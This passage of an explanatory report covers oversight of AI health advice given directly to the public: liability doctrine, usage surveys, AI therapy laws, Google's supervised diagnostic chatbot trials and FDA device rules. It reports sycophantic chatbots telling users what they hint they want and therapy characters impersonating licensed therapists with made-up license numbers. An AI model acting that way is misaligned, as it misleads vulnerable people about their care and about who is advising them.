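# Oversight of AI Advice Given Directly to the Public

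## What a professional adds between a tool and a patient

Direct-to-consumer AI is any AI service that gives advice directly to the public, with no professional reviewing it first. General chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude do this for questions about health, law and money, and so do many specialized apps. Older rules for expert tools mostly developed around a professional intermediary, a licensed person between a tool or product and the person affected who can check, adapt or refuse what the tool offers. A hospital may use clinical decision support, software that makes recommendations about a patient's diagnosis or treatment, but a doctor reads each recommendation before it affects the patient. Lawyers and financial advisers play much the same role for their clients. Most of the lawsuits, regulation and experiments so far concern health, and the intermediary's role is also easiest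 to see in a medical example.

### One question, with and without a doctor

Suppose a 61-year-old woman takes metoprolol, a common heart and blood pressure medicine. For a month she has felt tired, and dizzy when she stands up. She asks a chatbot whether the tablets could be the cause and whether she can stop taking them.

A patient who feels tired and dizzy on metoprolol can find a decent general answer in any drug reference. Both are known side effects, but nobody should stop the drug suddenly, because that can cause chest pain or even a heart attack, especially in people with heart disease. A current chatbot will probably tell her this much, and it may ask what else she takes. She then decides what to do with the answer. She might take half a tablet for a few days, feel better and stop, without anyone else knowing that she had asked.

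AP (2026) described a 42-year-old Texan on weight-loss injections who asks ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 2,406 US adults in which 21.5% had used ChatGPT for health information. Nearly a third of those users had changed their medications because of what they read.

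Suppose the same woman phones her doctor, who has the chatbot's answer open on the screen. The tool and its text are the same, but the doctor does seven additional jobs.

1. Gather the facts she did not think to mention. Her record shows that she takes metoprolol for angina, which has been quiet for so long that she thinks of the tablets as blood pressure pills. Asked about new medicines, she remembers that another clinic started her on paroxetine, an antidepressant, six weeks ago.
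2. Fit general information to the individual. Paroxetine slows the breakdown of metoprolol, so an ordinary dose can act like a much larger one. The doctor has her come in, finds a pulse of 46 and suspects the combination. A lower dose or a different antidepressant may solve the problem without leaving her angina untreated.
3. Pass on warnings. The doctor explains the danger of stopping suddenly in terms of her own chest pain, and checks that she has understood.
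4. Catch the tool's errors. Had the text on the screen ruled out an interaction between the two drugs, the doctor or the pharmacist would have had a fair chance of spotting the mistake.
5. Notice when things get worse. The doctor checks her pulse again a week later.
6. Refer onward. If she had fainted, the doctor would have sent her to an emergency department. Deciding how urgently a person needs care, and where, is triage; sending someone to less urgent care than they need is under-triage, and the opposite error is over-triage. When an AI service passes a case to a person or service able to act on it, the usual word is escalation.
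7. Answer for mistakes. The advice goes into her chart under the doctor's name. If it was careless, she can sue, and a licensing board can act.

Doctors do not do all of this reliably, as the first job shows. Clinicians at hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission already have to ask about every substance a patient takes, including herbal remedies and supplements. Yet Etkin and Joralemon cite a meta-analysis in which patients disclosed using these complementary medicines only about a third of the time, often because no clinician had asked. The fair comparison for a chatbot is a hurried doctor who sometimes forgets to ask.

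A professional seems most valuable for catching errors, although the best-known examples are getting old. In one study that Etkin and Joralemon describe, investigators asked ChatGPT whether patients could take Paxlovid, the Covid antiviral, together with the heart drug verapamil. ChatGPT said the two do not interact, but an ingredient of Paxlovid slows the breakdown of verapamil, which can make blood pressure fall dangerously. The investigators judged nearly three-quarters of the chatbot's answers to drug questions incomplete or wrong, but they published in 2024, and that rate is a poor guide to the models of late 2026. The example still shows how a professional can help, because a prescriber would have reason to distrust that answer when a patient would not.

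The fifth and seventh jobs both depend on somebody knowing that the advice exists. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, retell the case of a 60-year-old man who consulted ChatGPT about cutting chloride out of his diet, replaced his table salt with sodium bromide, and was hospitalized with paranoia and hallucinations. His physicians learned about the chatbot only after days of treatment, and they never managed to retrieve the conversation. DeVerna and colleagues argue that a clinician's advice leaves a chart entry and a harmful drug generates an adverse-event report, whereas a chatbot exchange leaves no record outside the platform. This slightly overstates the problem, since most users can reread their own chats, but a doctor sees those chats only if the patient thinks to show them, and a regulator doesn't see them at all.

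Etkin and Joralemon partly accept the objection that patients have always brought home half-understood advice from websites and relatives, and they do not claim that chatbots are less accurate than good medical websites. They think chatbots differ because the answer is tailored to the person's question, because the person can argue with the chatbot, and because language models tend toward sycophancy, which means going along with what a user seems to want. For example, a chatbot may tell a woman she can stop taking her tablets because her question hinted that she wanted to.

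### The learned intermediary doctrine

One rule in American product law depends on professionals doing several of these jobs. A maker normally has a legal duty to warn users about a product's known or knowable dangers. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, however, the maker of a prescription drug or device meets that duty by warning the prescriber, not the patient. Alabama's Supreme Court called this "an understandable exception" to the general rule in a 1984 decision, which the defense law firm Reed Smith quotes in its survey of the 50 states.

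The name comes from *Sterling Drug v. Cornish*, which the federal appeals court for the Eighth Circuit decided in 1966. Chloroquine had damaged a patient's retinas, and the manufacturer lost because it had not warned doctors properly. The judges described the doctor as a learned intermediary between the purchaser and the manufacturer. They reasoned that a doctor who knows about a side effect and its early symptoms has a good chance of preventing the injury. So the original argument was about watching the patient (the fifth job above) as well as passing on what the label contains.

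The modern version of the rule appears in section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published in 1998 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars whose summaries of US law carry great weight with courts. The maker must warn the prescribers and other health-care providers who are in a position to reduce the risk. It must warn the patient directly if it knows, or has reason to know, that no provider will be in that position.

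Courts give fairly consistent reasons for the rule. *A New Intermediary* (2025), a note by the law firm Winston & Strawn, takes three premises from *Reyes v. Wyeth Laboratories*, a 1974 appeals court decision: physicians have the specialized knowledge to weigh a drug's risks and benefits, they have a direct relationship with the patient, and they are best placed to give personalized advice, including warnings. The rule is justified only to the extent that these premises describe what doctors actually do.

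Winston & Strawn also ask whether an AI system that takes the physician's place should itself count as a learned intermediary. They argue that the doctrine assumes doctors know more about prescription medicines than consumers do, and that an AI may too. Perhaps it does, but knowledge is only one of the three premises. The suggestion would also leave the patient in an odd position, because the rule excuses the maker from warning her on the assumption that someone else, who owes her duties of their own, will do so.

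The doctrine covers only makers' warnings. The doctor's duties to the patient come from malpractice and informed consent law, as Etkin and Joralemon explain, but discussions of AI often blur this distinction. Malpractice law holds the doctor to the standard of care, meaning what a reasonably careful professional would have done in the same situation. Informed consent law requires the doctor to tell patients about the risks and alternatives they need to know to make a choice.

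In the metoprolol case, the drug's maker has met its duty once it has adequately warned prescribers about sudden withdrawal. If the doctor forgets to mention it and the woman has a heart attack, her claim is against the doctor. The chatbot's developer has no prescriber to warn and nobody else to take on the duty, so in Etkin and Joralemon's view the reason for shielding a manufacturer no longer applies. Which legal theory applies instead is unsettled, and the first lawsuits are still testing it.

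### How many people ask

About a third of American adults now use AI for health questions. The health policy organization KFF (2026) polled 1,343 adults in February and March and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year, compared with 80% who had asked a health professional and 68% who had used a search engine. A second KFF (2026) poll, in May, found that 29% used AI for health at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. The newest large survey, the Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026), found in June that 34% of adults use chatbots for at least one of eight health reasons. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% use them for triage, to help decide whether to go to a doctor.

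Many people who ask AI about their health also see a professional. In a survey by West Health (2026) and Gallup, more than half of recent users said they research questions before or after seeing a doctor. KFF found that 58% of people who had asked AI about their physical health later followed up with a doctor or other provider, as did 42% of those who had asked about their mental health. Some of the rest presumably had nothing that needed a doctor. But a doctor can review the AI's advice only if the patient mentions it, and in an American Medical Association survey cited by Etkin and Joralemon, 29% of physicians said no patient had ever told them about using AI. Etkin and Joralemon recommend that clinicians ask patients whether they have used it.

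Others have no doctor to phone. About one in five of the AI users in KFF's March poll cited the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason for asking AI, and nearly as many cited the lack of a regular provider or an appointment. Among users with household incomes under $40,000, a third cited cost. Time of day may matter too. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* analyzed 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from an opt-in US panel and found that about one in ten was mainly about health, more than for any other subject, and that the share peaked at around five and six in the morning. A panel of volunteers may not represent all users, but this one is independent of OpenAI.

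OpenAI's own numbers are far larger because they cover the whole world. In January 2026 it counted over 230 million people a week asking ChatGPT about health and wellness. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the figure had passed 300 million by July. That figure includes people building a healthier routine or preparing for an appointment, not only those seeking a diagnosis.

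OpenAI has built a product around this demand. In *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (January 7, 2026), it announced a separate space within ChatGPT where a small group of early users could connect medical records and apps such as Apple Health, then ask about test results, diet or an upcoming appointment. OpenAI found that people with access still held more than 70% of their health conversations elsewhere in ChatGPT. So when it began opening the feature to all adult US users on July 23, including those with free accounts, it let the chatbot use connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission.

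With connected records, a chatbot can do part of the first of the seven jobs. One that could see both clinics' prescriptions might well have caught the paroxetine. However, OpenAI warns that a medicine may stay on the list after a person has stopped taking it. It tells users to check important details against the original source, so the patient still has to do part of the job. The January announcement described the product as "not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and said it was meant to support clinicians' care, not replace it. This wording matters legally because a product's intended use, the purpose its maker gives it, largely decides whether the law treats it as a medical device.

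### Five views of oversight

Proposals for overseeing such services differ mainly in who should take over the professional's jobs. Some would keep a licensed professional involved, if need be through asynchronous oversight, where the AI takes the history and a clinician approves the advice before the patient sees it. Others would regulate the product as a medical device, requiring evidence before release and monitoring afterwards. Supporters of liability would let injured users sue the developer for a missing warning or a defect in the product's design. A fourth group would give AI services duties like a professional's, which would mean rethinking the bans on practicing fields such as medicine or law without a license. A fifth favors open access with clear information about what a service can and cannot do, partly because so many users have no professional to turn to.

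Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much risk adults may choose to take, but much of it is about facts: whether people can use the advice correctly on their own, whether the AI tells them to seek care when they need it, whether monitoring can replace review of each case, and whether liability makes advice safer or only more cautious.

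## The case for keeping a licensed professional in the path

Supporters of keeping a professional involved argue that patients may be unable to check the advice they receive. The woman on metoprolol cannot tell a sound answer from a merely fluent one, because judging it takes the knowledge she was asking for. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research as showing that patients "cannot be assumed to play any oversight role".

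On this view, general information can go to anybody, but advice about one person's diagnosis or treatment should reach that person only through someone who is trained to judge it and accountable for it. An AI may well know more pharmacology than a family doctor, but the doctor has to answer for approving careless advice and so has a personal reason to read it properly. In a statement quoted in Open Minds' *Illinois Enacts Law Prohibiting AI Therapy*, Mario Treto, who heads the Illinois agency that licenses therapists, said people deserve care from "real, qualified professionals and not computer programs".

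### What telehealth rules require

Medical boards took a similar position when websites began selling prescriptions. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license and discipline US doctors, publishes a model telemedicine policy for states to adapt. Under the policy, a doctor should establish a relationship with the patient before treating her, which means confirming who and where she is, telling her who the doctor is, and getting her consent. The doctor must then evaluate her well enough to support the diagnosis and the treatment. A video call is often enough, but the standard of care is the same as in an office, and under the policy a prescription based solely on an online questionnaire does not meet it.

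Doctors normally need a license in the state where the patient is. Brodeur and colleagues mention a woman whose telehealth visit fell through because she was outside Massachusetts that day.

Regulators have good reasons to distrust questionnaires. A form collects only the facts its designer thought to ask for, and nobody hears slurred speech or hesitation. A customer who wants a particular drug soon learns which answers produce it, and a doctor paid by the website for each order has little reason to refuse. In 2005 a Colorado psychiatrist approved an antidepressant for a 19-year-old Californian who had filled in an online form. The two never spoke, and the young man killed himself some weeks later. It is uncertain whether the drug contributed. California prosecuted the psychiatrist for practicing there without a license, and in *Hageseth v. Superior Court* (2007) a state appeals court let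 the prosecution go ahead.

Congress went further for controlled drugs such as opioids. The Ryan Haight Act of 2008, named after a California teenager who died after taking painkillers he had bought online, generally requires at least one in-person evaluation. Federal regulators have repeatedly waived that requirement since the pandemic. Some states have looser rules for ordinary medicines. Since 2019, California has let a questionnaire count as the examination if the doctor using it meets the standard of care.

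An AI interview avoids some weaknesses of a form because it can ask a follow-up question when an answer is odd. But there is still no doctor involved, and the boards' rules assume that a licensed person has considered the case and made a decision.

### The Illinois therapy law and its successors

Several states have written this view into law for therapy. Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 1, 2025, forbids anyone to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The fine is up to $10,000 per violation. According to the law firm HeplerBroom, the act also covers telehealth providers based elsewhere who serve Illinois residents.

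The act also limits what therapists may delegate to AI. They may use it for scheduling, billing and notes, and to draft treatment plans that they review and approve. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions, or hold any "therapeutic communication" with a client. The act defines this term broadly enough to include offering reassurance or asking questions to understand how the client feels. On a plain reading, an AI could not even take a client's history for a therapist who then made every decision personally.

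The law's supporters could point to real abuses. The Consumer Federation of America described therapy characters on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio that impersonated licensed therapists, supplied made-up license numbers and falsely promised confidentiality. The state also wanted to protect the jobs of behavioral health providers, a goal mentioned alongside protecting patients in a press release quoted by MindSite News' *AI Therapy for Mental Health Banned in Illinois* (2025). This economic aim is a reason to examine the safety argument closely, but it does not refute it.

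By November 2026, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) listed Illinois, Nevada and five states that had legislated that year: Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The laws it calls bans vary considerably. According to *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026), Tennessee's law targets AI systems that advertise or represent themselves as qualified mental health professionals. Maine's makes offering AI therapy without a licensed professional an unfair trade practice. Colorado gives therapists slightly more freedom than Illinois does. Its *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026) allow an AI to communicate with a client if the therapist takes part in real time.

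California came close to joining them. Its Senate Bill 903 would have required a licensed professional to validate AI-generated advice, according to *California pitches bill to block use of artificial intelligence chatbots* (So, 2026). Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, told Ibarra that AI could support clinicians but not practice psychotherapy (*As AI ‘Therapists’ Dish Out Advice*, 2026). The governor vetoed the bill, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026).

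### An AI that withholds its advice

Outside therapy, developers have tried to let the AI do the talking while a clinician keeps the decision. The most fully worked-out version of asynchronous oversight comes from Google. Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*, adapted AMIE, Google's experimental diagnostic chatbot, into a version called g-AMIE, where the "g" stands for guardrails. It works like this:

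1. The AI interviews the patient by text about symptoms, history, medicines and family.
2. Once it has a provisional list of possible diagnoses, it asks narrower questions to tell them apart. It does not show the patient the list.
3. It summarizes what it has heard, asks the patient to correct it, and explains that a physician will see the transcript.
4. A separate model checks every reply before it goes out and rewrites any that contain individualized medical advice, meaning a diagnosis or a recommendation tailored to this patient.
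5. The AI writes a clinical note, with its diagnoses and proposed plan, and drafts a message to the patient.
6. A physician reads the note beside the full transcript, edits whatever needs it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

The woman on metoprolol could answer the AI's questions at midnight and get her doctor's decision in the morning. If she asked whether to stop the tablets, the AI would have to decline. When a patient actor in Google's study asked whether the symptoms could mean cancer, g-AMIE acknowledged the worry and said it could not discuss specific possibilities.

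The study used 60 invented cases. Actors played each case three times, once with g-AMIE, once with one of 20 early-career primary care doctors, and once with one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Like g-AMIE, the human groups had to withhold advice and write up the case for a supervisor. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed the write-ups without knowing which of the three had done the interview, and an independent panel of physicians rated the results.

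The AI did better than the clinicians at interviewing. It covered 64% of the warning symptoms the case writers listed, against 40% and 52% for the two human groups. Its leading diagnosis was right in 82% of cases, against 53% for the early-career doctors and 63% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It avoided giving individual advice in 90% of consultations, about as often as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants (92%) and more often than the doctors (72%). These comparisons somewhat favor the AI, because Google designed the procedure around it and the clinicians had no training in such an unusual task. Individual advice is also hard to define, and three raters who labeled earlier AMIE conversations for it agreed only 80% of the time.

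The results for the supervising doctors give this view less support. The doctors accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93% of cases, and they reported a clinically significant reason to edit about 40% of the sections they saw across all three groups. Yet in 93% of g-AMIE's cases the edits did not improve the quality of the diagnoses, and in 22% they made it worse. The panel judged that the message to the patient had not received appropriate edits in 43% of cases.

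Vedadi and colleagues offer several explanations. The supervisors had no training in the task, could not contact the patient directly, and may have disagreed with the raters about what a good note looks like. There was also little to improve, since g-AMIE was usually right about the diagnosis. The supervisors reliably corrected facts the AI had made up, and they often added a recommendation for more urgent care, which could matter more to a patient than a reordered list of diagnoses. Even so, the result is weak for a design whose safety is supposed to come from the physician's review.

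### Watching the conversation live

Brodeur and colleagues tested AMIE with real patients under much heavier supervision. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent care appointments at a Boston primary care clinic chatted with it up to five days beforehand. This version told patients about possible diagnoses, with disclaimers, as something to discuss at the visit.

One of seven internists watched each conversation live through a shared screen, with camera and microphone off. The internist had instructions to stop the chat if the patient asked to end it, or if there was an immediate risk of harm to the patient or others, serious distress caused by the AI, or potential for clinical harm. Afterwards, the same internist spoke to the patient and corrected any mistakes.

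The supervisors never had to stop a conversation. They commented three times: to rule out a possible emergency, to clarify when the patient should seek emergency care, and to correct a surgery date that AMIE had placed in the future. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Physicians who compared AMIE's plans with those of the patients' own clinicians, without knowing which were which, found the two sets similarly safe and appropriate, though the clinicians' plans were more practical and cost-effective.

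None of the 100 conversations was stopped, which is encouraging, but by the usual statistical rule the true rate could still be as high as about 3%. At the scale of a public chatbot, that would be a very large number of people. The clinic had already screened out emergencies, and the study excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed how they behaved.

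Live supervision gives the most protection of these arrangements, but it saves the least time because it occupies a physician for the whole conversation. Brodeur and colleagues used it to gather safety evidence and do not present it as a way to run a clinic.

### Correcting the AI after it has spoken

Two other services let the AI's messages reach people first and had humans check them soon afterwards. Alan, a French health insurer, runs a chat service where members can ask doctors questions, and in 2024 it added a chatbot called Mo. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. A doctor must rate each of Mo's messages within 15 minutes and can hide a bad one, but must then take over the conversation. When Mo has finished, the doctor reviews the whole exchange and writes to the patient to confirm or add to the advice.

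Mo completed 298 conversations in a three-week trial. Doctors rated 45 of its 1,265 messages as poor and hid three. They rated 95% of conversations good or excellent, and found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one. The good ratings deserve some caution because Alan paid for the study and the raters were its own doctors. The models behind Mo are also now two years old.

The timing of the reviews matters more than the ratings. Mo answered almost instantly, patients typically replied in about a minute, and a conversation included only about four messages from Mo, so a patient could read all of the advice before the first review was due. For most questions this hardly matters, because the doctor's closing message arrives soon enough to correct any mistakes, but it would matter if Mo had told someone with chest pain to wait until morning.

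Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, had a similar arrangement with a longer delay. Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to use it or to join a waiting list in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. Symptoms fell significantly more among the users. The National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* explains that staff checked all of Therabot's responses after it had sent them, and contacted the participant if one was inappropriate. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct the chatbot, such as when it gave medical advice.

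Those numbers are small for a trial whose participants sent an average of 260 messages each, but someone had to read everything to find them. Nicholas Jacobson, one of the lead researchers, monitored all the messages himself, according to MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety*. His colleague Michael Heinz said afterwards that no generative AI was ready to work fully autonomously in mental health care.

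### Approving without checking

Critics of this view often predict that a doctor with a long queue of drafts, nearly all of them fine, will start approving them without careful review. None of these trials tested that directly, since the doctors knew that researchers were studying them and did the job for weeks or months, not years. There is a hint of the problem in the Boston study, where the patients' own clinicians were supposed to read AMIE's transcript or summary before the visit. In 16 of the 60 surveys they returned, they said they had not had a chance to. The documents came by email, outside the clinic's record system, and sometimes too late. These clinicians still saw the patient, but a doctor who sees only the draft would have no second chance to assess the case.

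*The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions for giving clinicians a real chance to review the decisions of AI that prescribes, as in Utah's pilot of prescription renewals without a physician. LaRocco, Tan and colleagues fear that clinicians will otherwise be blamed for decisions they had no real opportunity to check. First, the AI must stop and pass the case to a clinician whenever its confidence falls below a set level, and that confidence must be calibrated, so that decisions made with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time. Second, it must explain why it is unsure. Third, it must show its reasoning for the particular decision, since average accuracy figures don't help a doctor with an individual patient.

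LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers, three-quarters of them physicians. Two-thirds said they would not permit AI prescribing without a mechanism for escalating uncertain cases to a clinician. The information they wanted on the screen depended on why the AI was uncertain. If several drugs were defensible, 71% wanted a summary of the options. If the AI had seen few patients like this one, only 37% wanted that summary, and 47% wanted the patient's clinical data with no recommendation. LaRocco and colleagues favor withholding the recommendation in that situation because doctors tend to defer to a suggestion on the screen even when it is wrong.

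The survey also asked who would be responsible if a patient had a serious reaction to a drug the AI had prescribed. In all four versions of the story, respondents put more responsibility on organizations (the AI company, the regulator and the health system) than on individuals. That comparison averages the clinician with the patient, who got the least blame throughout, so it understates the clinician's share. Respondents blamed a clinician slightly more for agreeing with an AI that had reported low confidence than for agreeing with a confident one. LaRocco and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians accept responsibility when they have a real chance to judge. But the difference was only 0.16 points on a scale from 0 to 5, and respondents may have thought it careless to approve a drug when the AI had reported low confidence. Most respondents worked in a single university hospital system.

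Asking doctors to scrutinize only the uncertain cases is more realistic than asking them to scrutinize every case. But supporters of professional review would then be giving up review of every case, and confident advice would go out unchecked even when it was wrong. If they insist on reviewing everything, they could test the reviewers by slipping in drafts with known errors, much as airports test baggage screeners with images of weapons.

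### Doctors' time and the chatbots nobody supervises

Review also takes up doctors' time, and a shortage of that time is what sends many people to chatbots. Vedadi and colleagues found that supervising g-AMIE took about 40% less of a doctor's time than a full text consultation in an earlier study. That saving would let the same doctor handle about two-thirds more patients, which would help a clinic a great deal but fall far short of what the general public would need. According to OpenAI, 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health each week. If one in ten of them had a question that needed approval, and each approval took five minutes, the work would occupy over 60,000 doctors full-time.

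Supporters reply that much of this traffic is requests for general information, which they would exempt from review, and that a pharmacist or nurse could approve many of the answers. Both points help, but neither does much for someone who asks before dawn. Alan ran Mo only between 9 am and 11 pm during its trial.

The hardest objection to answer is that people can open an unsupervised chatbot instead. Popular Science's *Illinois’ ban on AI therapy won’t stop people from asking chatbots* made this point within days after the Illinois law was signed. The act exempts self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy, and the Daily Herald reported that it was unclear whether a disclaimer would be enough for a chatbot to comply. Enforcement depends on complaints, and a person who finds a general chatbot comforting is unlikely to file one.

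Supporters can fairly answer that licensing laws can stop a company from selling a product as therapy when no therapist is involved, even though they have never stopped people from taking advice from friends. The fake license numbers show that stopping this is worthwhile. That argument justifies a law like Tennessee's, but not a ban on licensed therapists letting clients talk to a chatbot when the therapist's staff will read every message. Illinois forbids this arrangement, although it is close to the one that worked in the Therabot trial. Yet a client can legally go home and talk to ChatGPT with nobody else reading the messages.

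## The case for regulating the product as a medical device

Supporters of device regulation want someone to check the product that generates the answers if no professional checks each answer. Millions of people get advice from the same model, so a fault in how it handles heart medicines can affect everyone who asks about them. None of those people could detect the fault from a single conversation. A regulator can require the developer to run thousands of test conversations before release and keep checking afterwards. This testing costs little more as the number of users grows, whereas a doctor who approves draft answers has to read every one.

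People buy health products such as ibuprofen and home pregnancy tests without seeing a professional, so the FDA checks the product instead, and sometimes the maker must show that ordinary customers can follow the label. On this view, health chatbots should be regulated the same way. The woman on metoprolol would still decide alone whether to stop her tablets, but the chatbot's maker would have shown that it reliably warns people not to stop suddenly. Testing the chatbot would not get her pulse checked a week later, so this approach suits some of the doctor's seven jobs, such as passing on warnings and catching the tool's errors, much better than others.

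### How US law sorts health software

Under American law, a product is a medical device if its intended use is to diagnose, cure, treat, mitigate or prevent a disease, and software can qualify. The FDA sorts devices by risk. Most Class I devices, such as tongue depressors, can go on sale without review. Class II devices usually need a clearance called a 510(k), for which the maker must show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Class III devices, such as pacemakers, need full approval, usually with clinical trials.

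In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress took several kinds of software out of the definition. Clinical decision support escapes device status if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyze medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a sensor.
2. It displays, analyzes or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or a clinical guideline.
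3. It supports a health care professional, or gives that professional recommendations, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that he or she need not rely primarily on the software.

The third and fourth criteria depend on having a professional between the software and the patient. Congress could exempt this software because a trained person would judge each recommendation before acting on it. The exemption therefore does not cover software that advises patients, even if the program is otherwise identical. A tool that flags the interaction between metoprolol and paroxetine for a doctor can qualify for this exemption, but a version that tells the patient what to do about the interaction cannot.

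Yet general chatbots answer such questions every day without FDA review, mainly because of their intended use. Their makers offer them as general assistants, and OpenAI disclaims diagnosis and treatment even for its health product. The FDA can look beyond disclaimers to how a maker advertises and distributes its product, but MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots were still outside the agency's purview.

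Two FDA policies can leave more specialized apps unregulated. Under the general wellness policy, the agency does not regulate low-risk products for healthy living, such as an app that encourages exercise or better sleep. In 2024 the diabetes company Dexcom added a generative AI feature to its over-the-counter glucose sensors. The feature turns users' data into personalized wellness recommendations, and Dexcom told MedTech Dive that it did not require a submission to the FDA.

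The other policy is enforcement discretion, under which the FDA chooses not to enforce the device rules against some low-risk software that may well be a device. The agency's policy on mobile apps has long extended this discretion to programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to list possible conditions and advise the user when to see a doctor. The FDA had simple questionnaires in mind when it wrote the policy, before large language models existed, but its description of these programs fits quite well with what many people now ask a chatbot to do.

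In January 2026 the FDA revised and mostly loosened its guidance on decision support and wellness products. It had previously expected exempt decision support software to give professionals a list of options. Now it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one option, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The FDA also gave makers of wearables more room to estimate measurements such as blood pressure, as long as they do not present the result as medical. Six months earlier, it had sent the wearables company Whoop a warning letter over a blood pressure feature. Neither guidance document sets out a policy on decision support for patients.

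### Placing advice on a grid

The FDA came closer to that subject on August 18, 2026, when it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. Generative AI produces text, images or other content. The paper is not guidance, even in draft, and the FDA expressly left open whether its existing legal powers would cover the ideas in it. The paper also concerns only software that already counts as a device. The law firm Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the agency did not explain which generative AI functions count as devices, which is the first thing many developers need to know.

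The central idea is a grid that ranks risk on two axes. The first is how directly a function acts, and Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four levels. A function may inform users without steering them, as a heart disease risk score does. It may direct them toward an action, for example by strongly recommending emergency care. Or it may act itself, either under a professional's supervision or on its own. The second axis is how much harm could follow if somebody relied on a wrong output. An AI that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat would rank below one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even if both act with the same independence.

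Suppose one person asks a chatbot about a poison ivy rash and another asks about chest pain. Four possible answers would fall on the grid roughly as follows.

| Answer | How directly it acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A poison ivy rash usually clears up within a few weeks | Informs | Limited |
| Put hydrocortisone cream on the rash | Directs | Limited |
| Chest pain can come from the heart, the stomach or a strained muscle | Informs | Possibly severe |
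| This sounds like a strained muscle, so you can wait until morning | Directs | Severe |

Two of these rows follow the FDA's own examples. According to Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), the agency gives hydrocortisone for poison ivy a low place on the grid and gives a high place to the decision whether to go to an emergency department with chest pain, although the software only provides information in both cases. The maker of a chest pain tool would need much stronger evidence than the maker of a poison ivy tool.

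The poison ivy example assumes the diagnosis is already known. Someone who reports only a rash and feeling feverish may have meningococcal disease, in which case advice to try a cream could be fatal. A product that will discuss any rash therefore belongs much higher on the grid than one that only explains how to treat poison ivy. By the same logic, a general chatbot would rank as high-risk if it were a device, because people can ask it about anything.

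The FDA is also considering whether patient-facing functions carry more risk than those for professionals, because patients may not recognize a wrong answer. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency sees a parallel between this question and the fourth criterion for decision support, since both depend on whether the user knows enough to judge the output.

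A maker could not easily lower its product's ranking through careful wording. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an answer may become more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words such as "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make it less directive. This seems right, because if a chatbot told the woman on metoprolol to halve her dose and then talk to her doctor, she might well halve it that evening and see the doctor in three weeks. The FDA would also assess realistic conversations as a whole, because a conversation like hers could begin with a question about side effects and end with a timetable for stopping the drug.

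The FDA would count over-triage, or directing people to more urgent care than they need, as a harm alongside under-triage, because it wastes resources, frightens patients and, over time, leads people to ignore the advice. A maker therefore could not avoid causing harm by sending everyone to the emergency department.

### Exams and supervised practice for a device

The FDA models its approach to evidence before release on medical training. Nobody can test a doctor on every possible case, so doctors take exams and then practice under supervision. A device that accepts open-ended questions can't be tested exhaustively either, so its maker would first benchmark it with standardized tests that don't involve patients. These tests would cover the finished product, since the same model can behave quite differently with other instructions and safeguards.

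Innolitics lists ten elements of benchmarking, from which a maker would select those that fit the device's intended use and risk.

| Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|
| Recognizing danger | How soon it escalates as a case develops, and whether it reassures people too readily |
| Staying within scope | Whether manipulation or a long conversation can push it beyond its purpose; refusing too much also counts as a failure |
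| Admitting uncertainty | False confidence about disputed or outdated facts |
| Clinical knowledge | Current guidelines, drug interactions and patients with special needs |
| Gathering information | Useful follow-up questions, and whether it settles on a diagnosis too early |
| Calculation | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, unit conversions and implausible values |
| Communication | Whether people with low health literacy can follow it, and whether it encourages blind trust |
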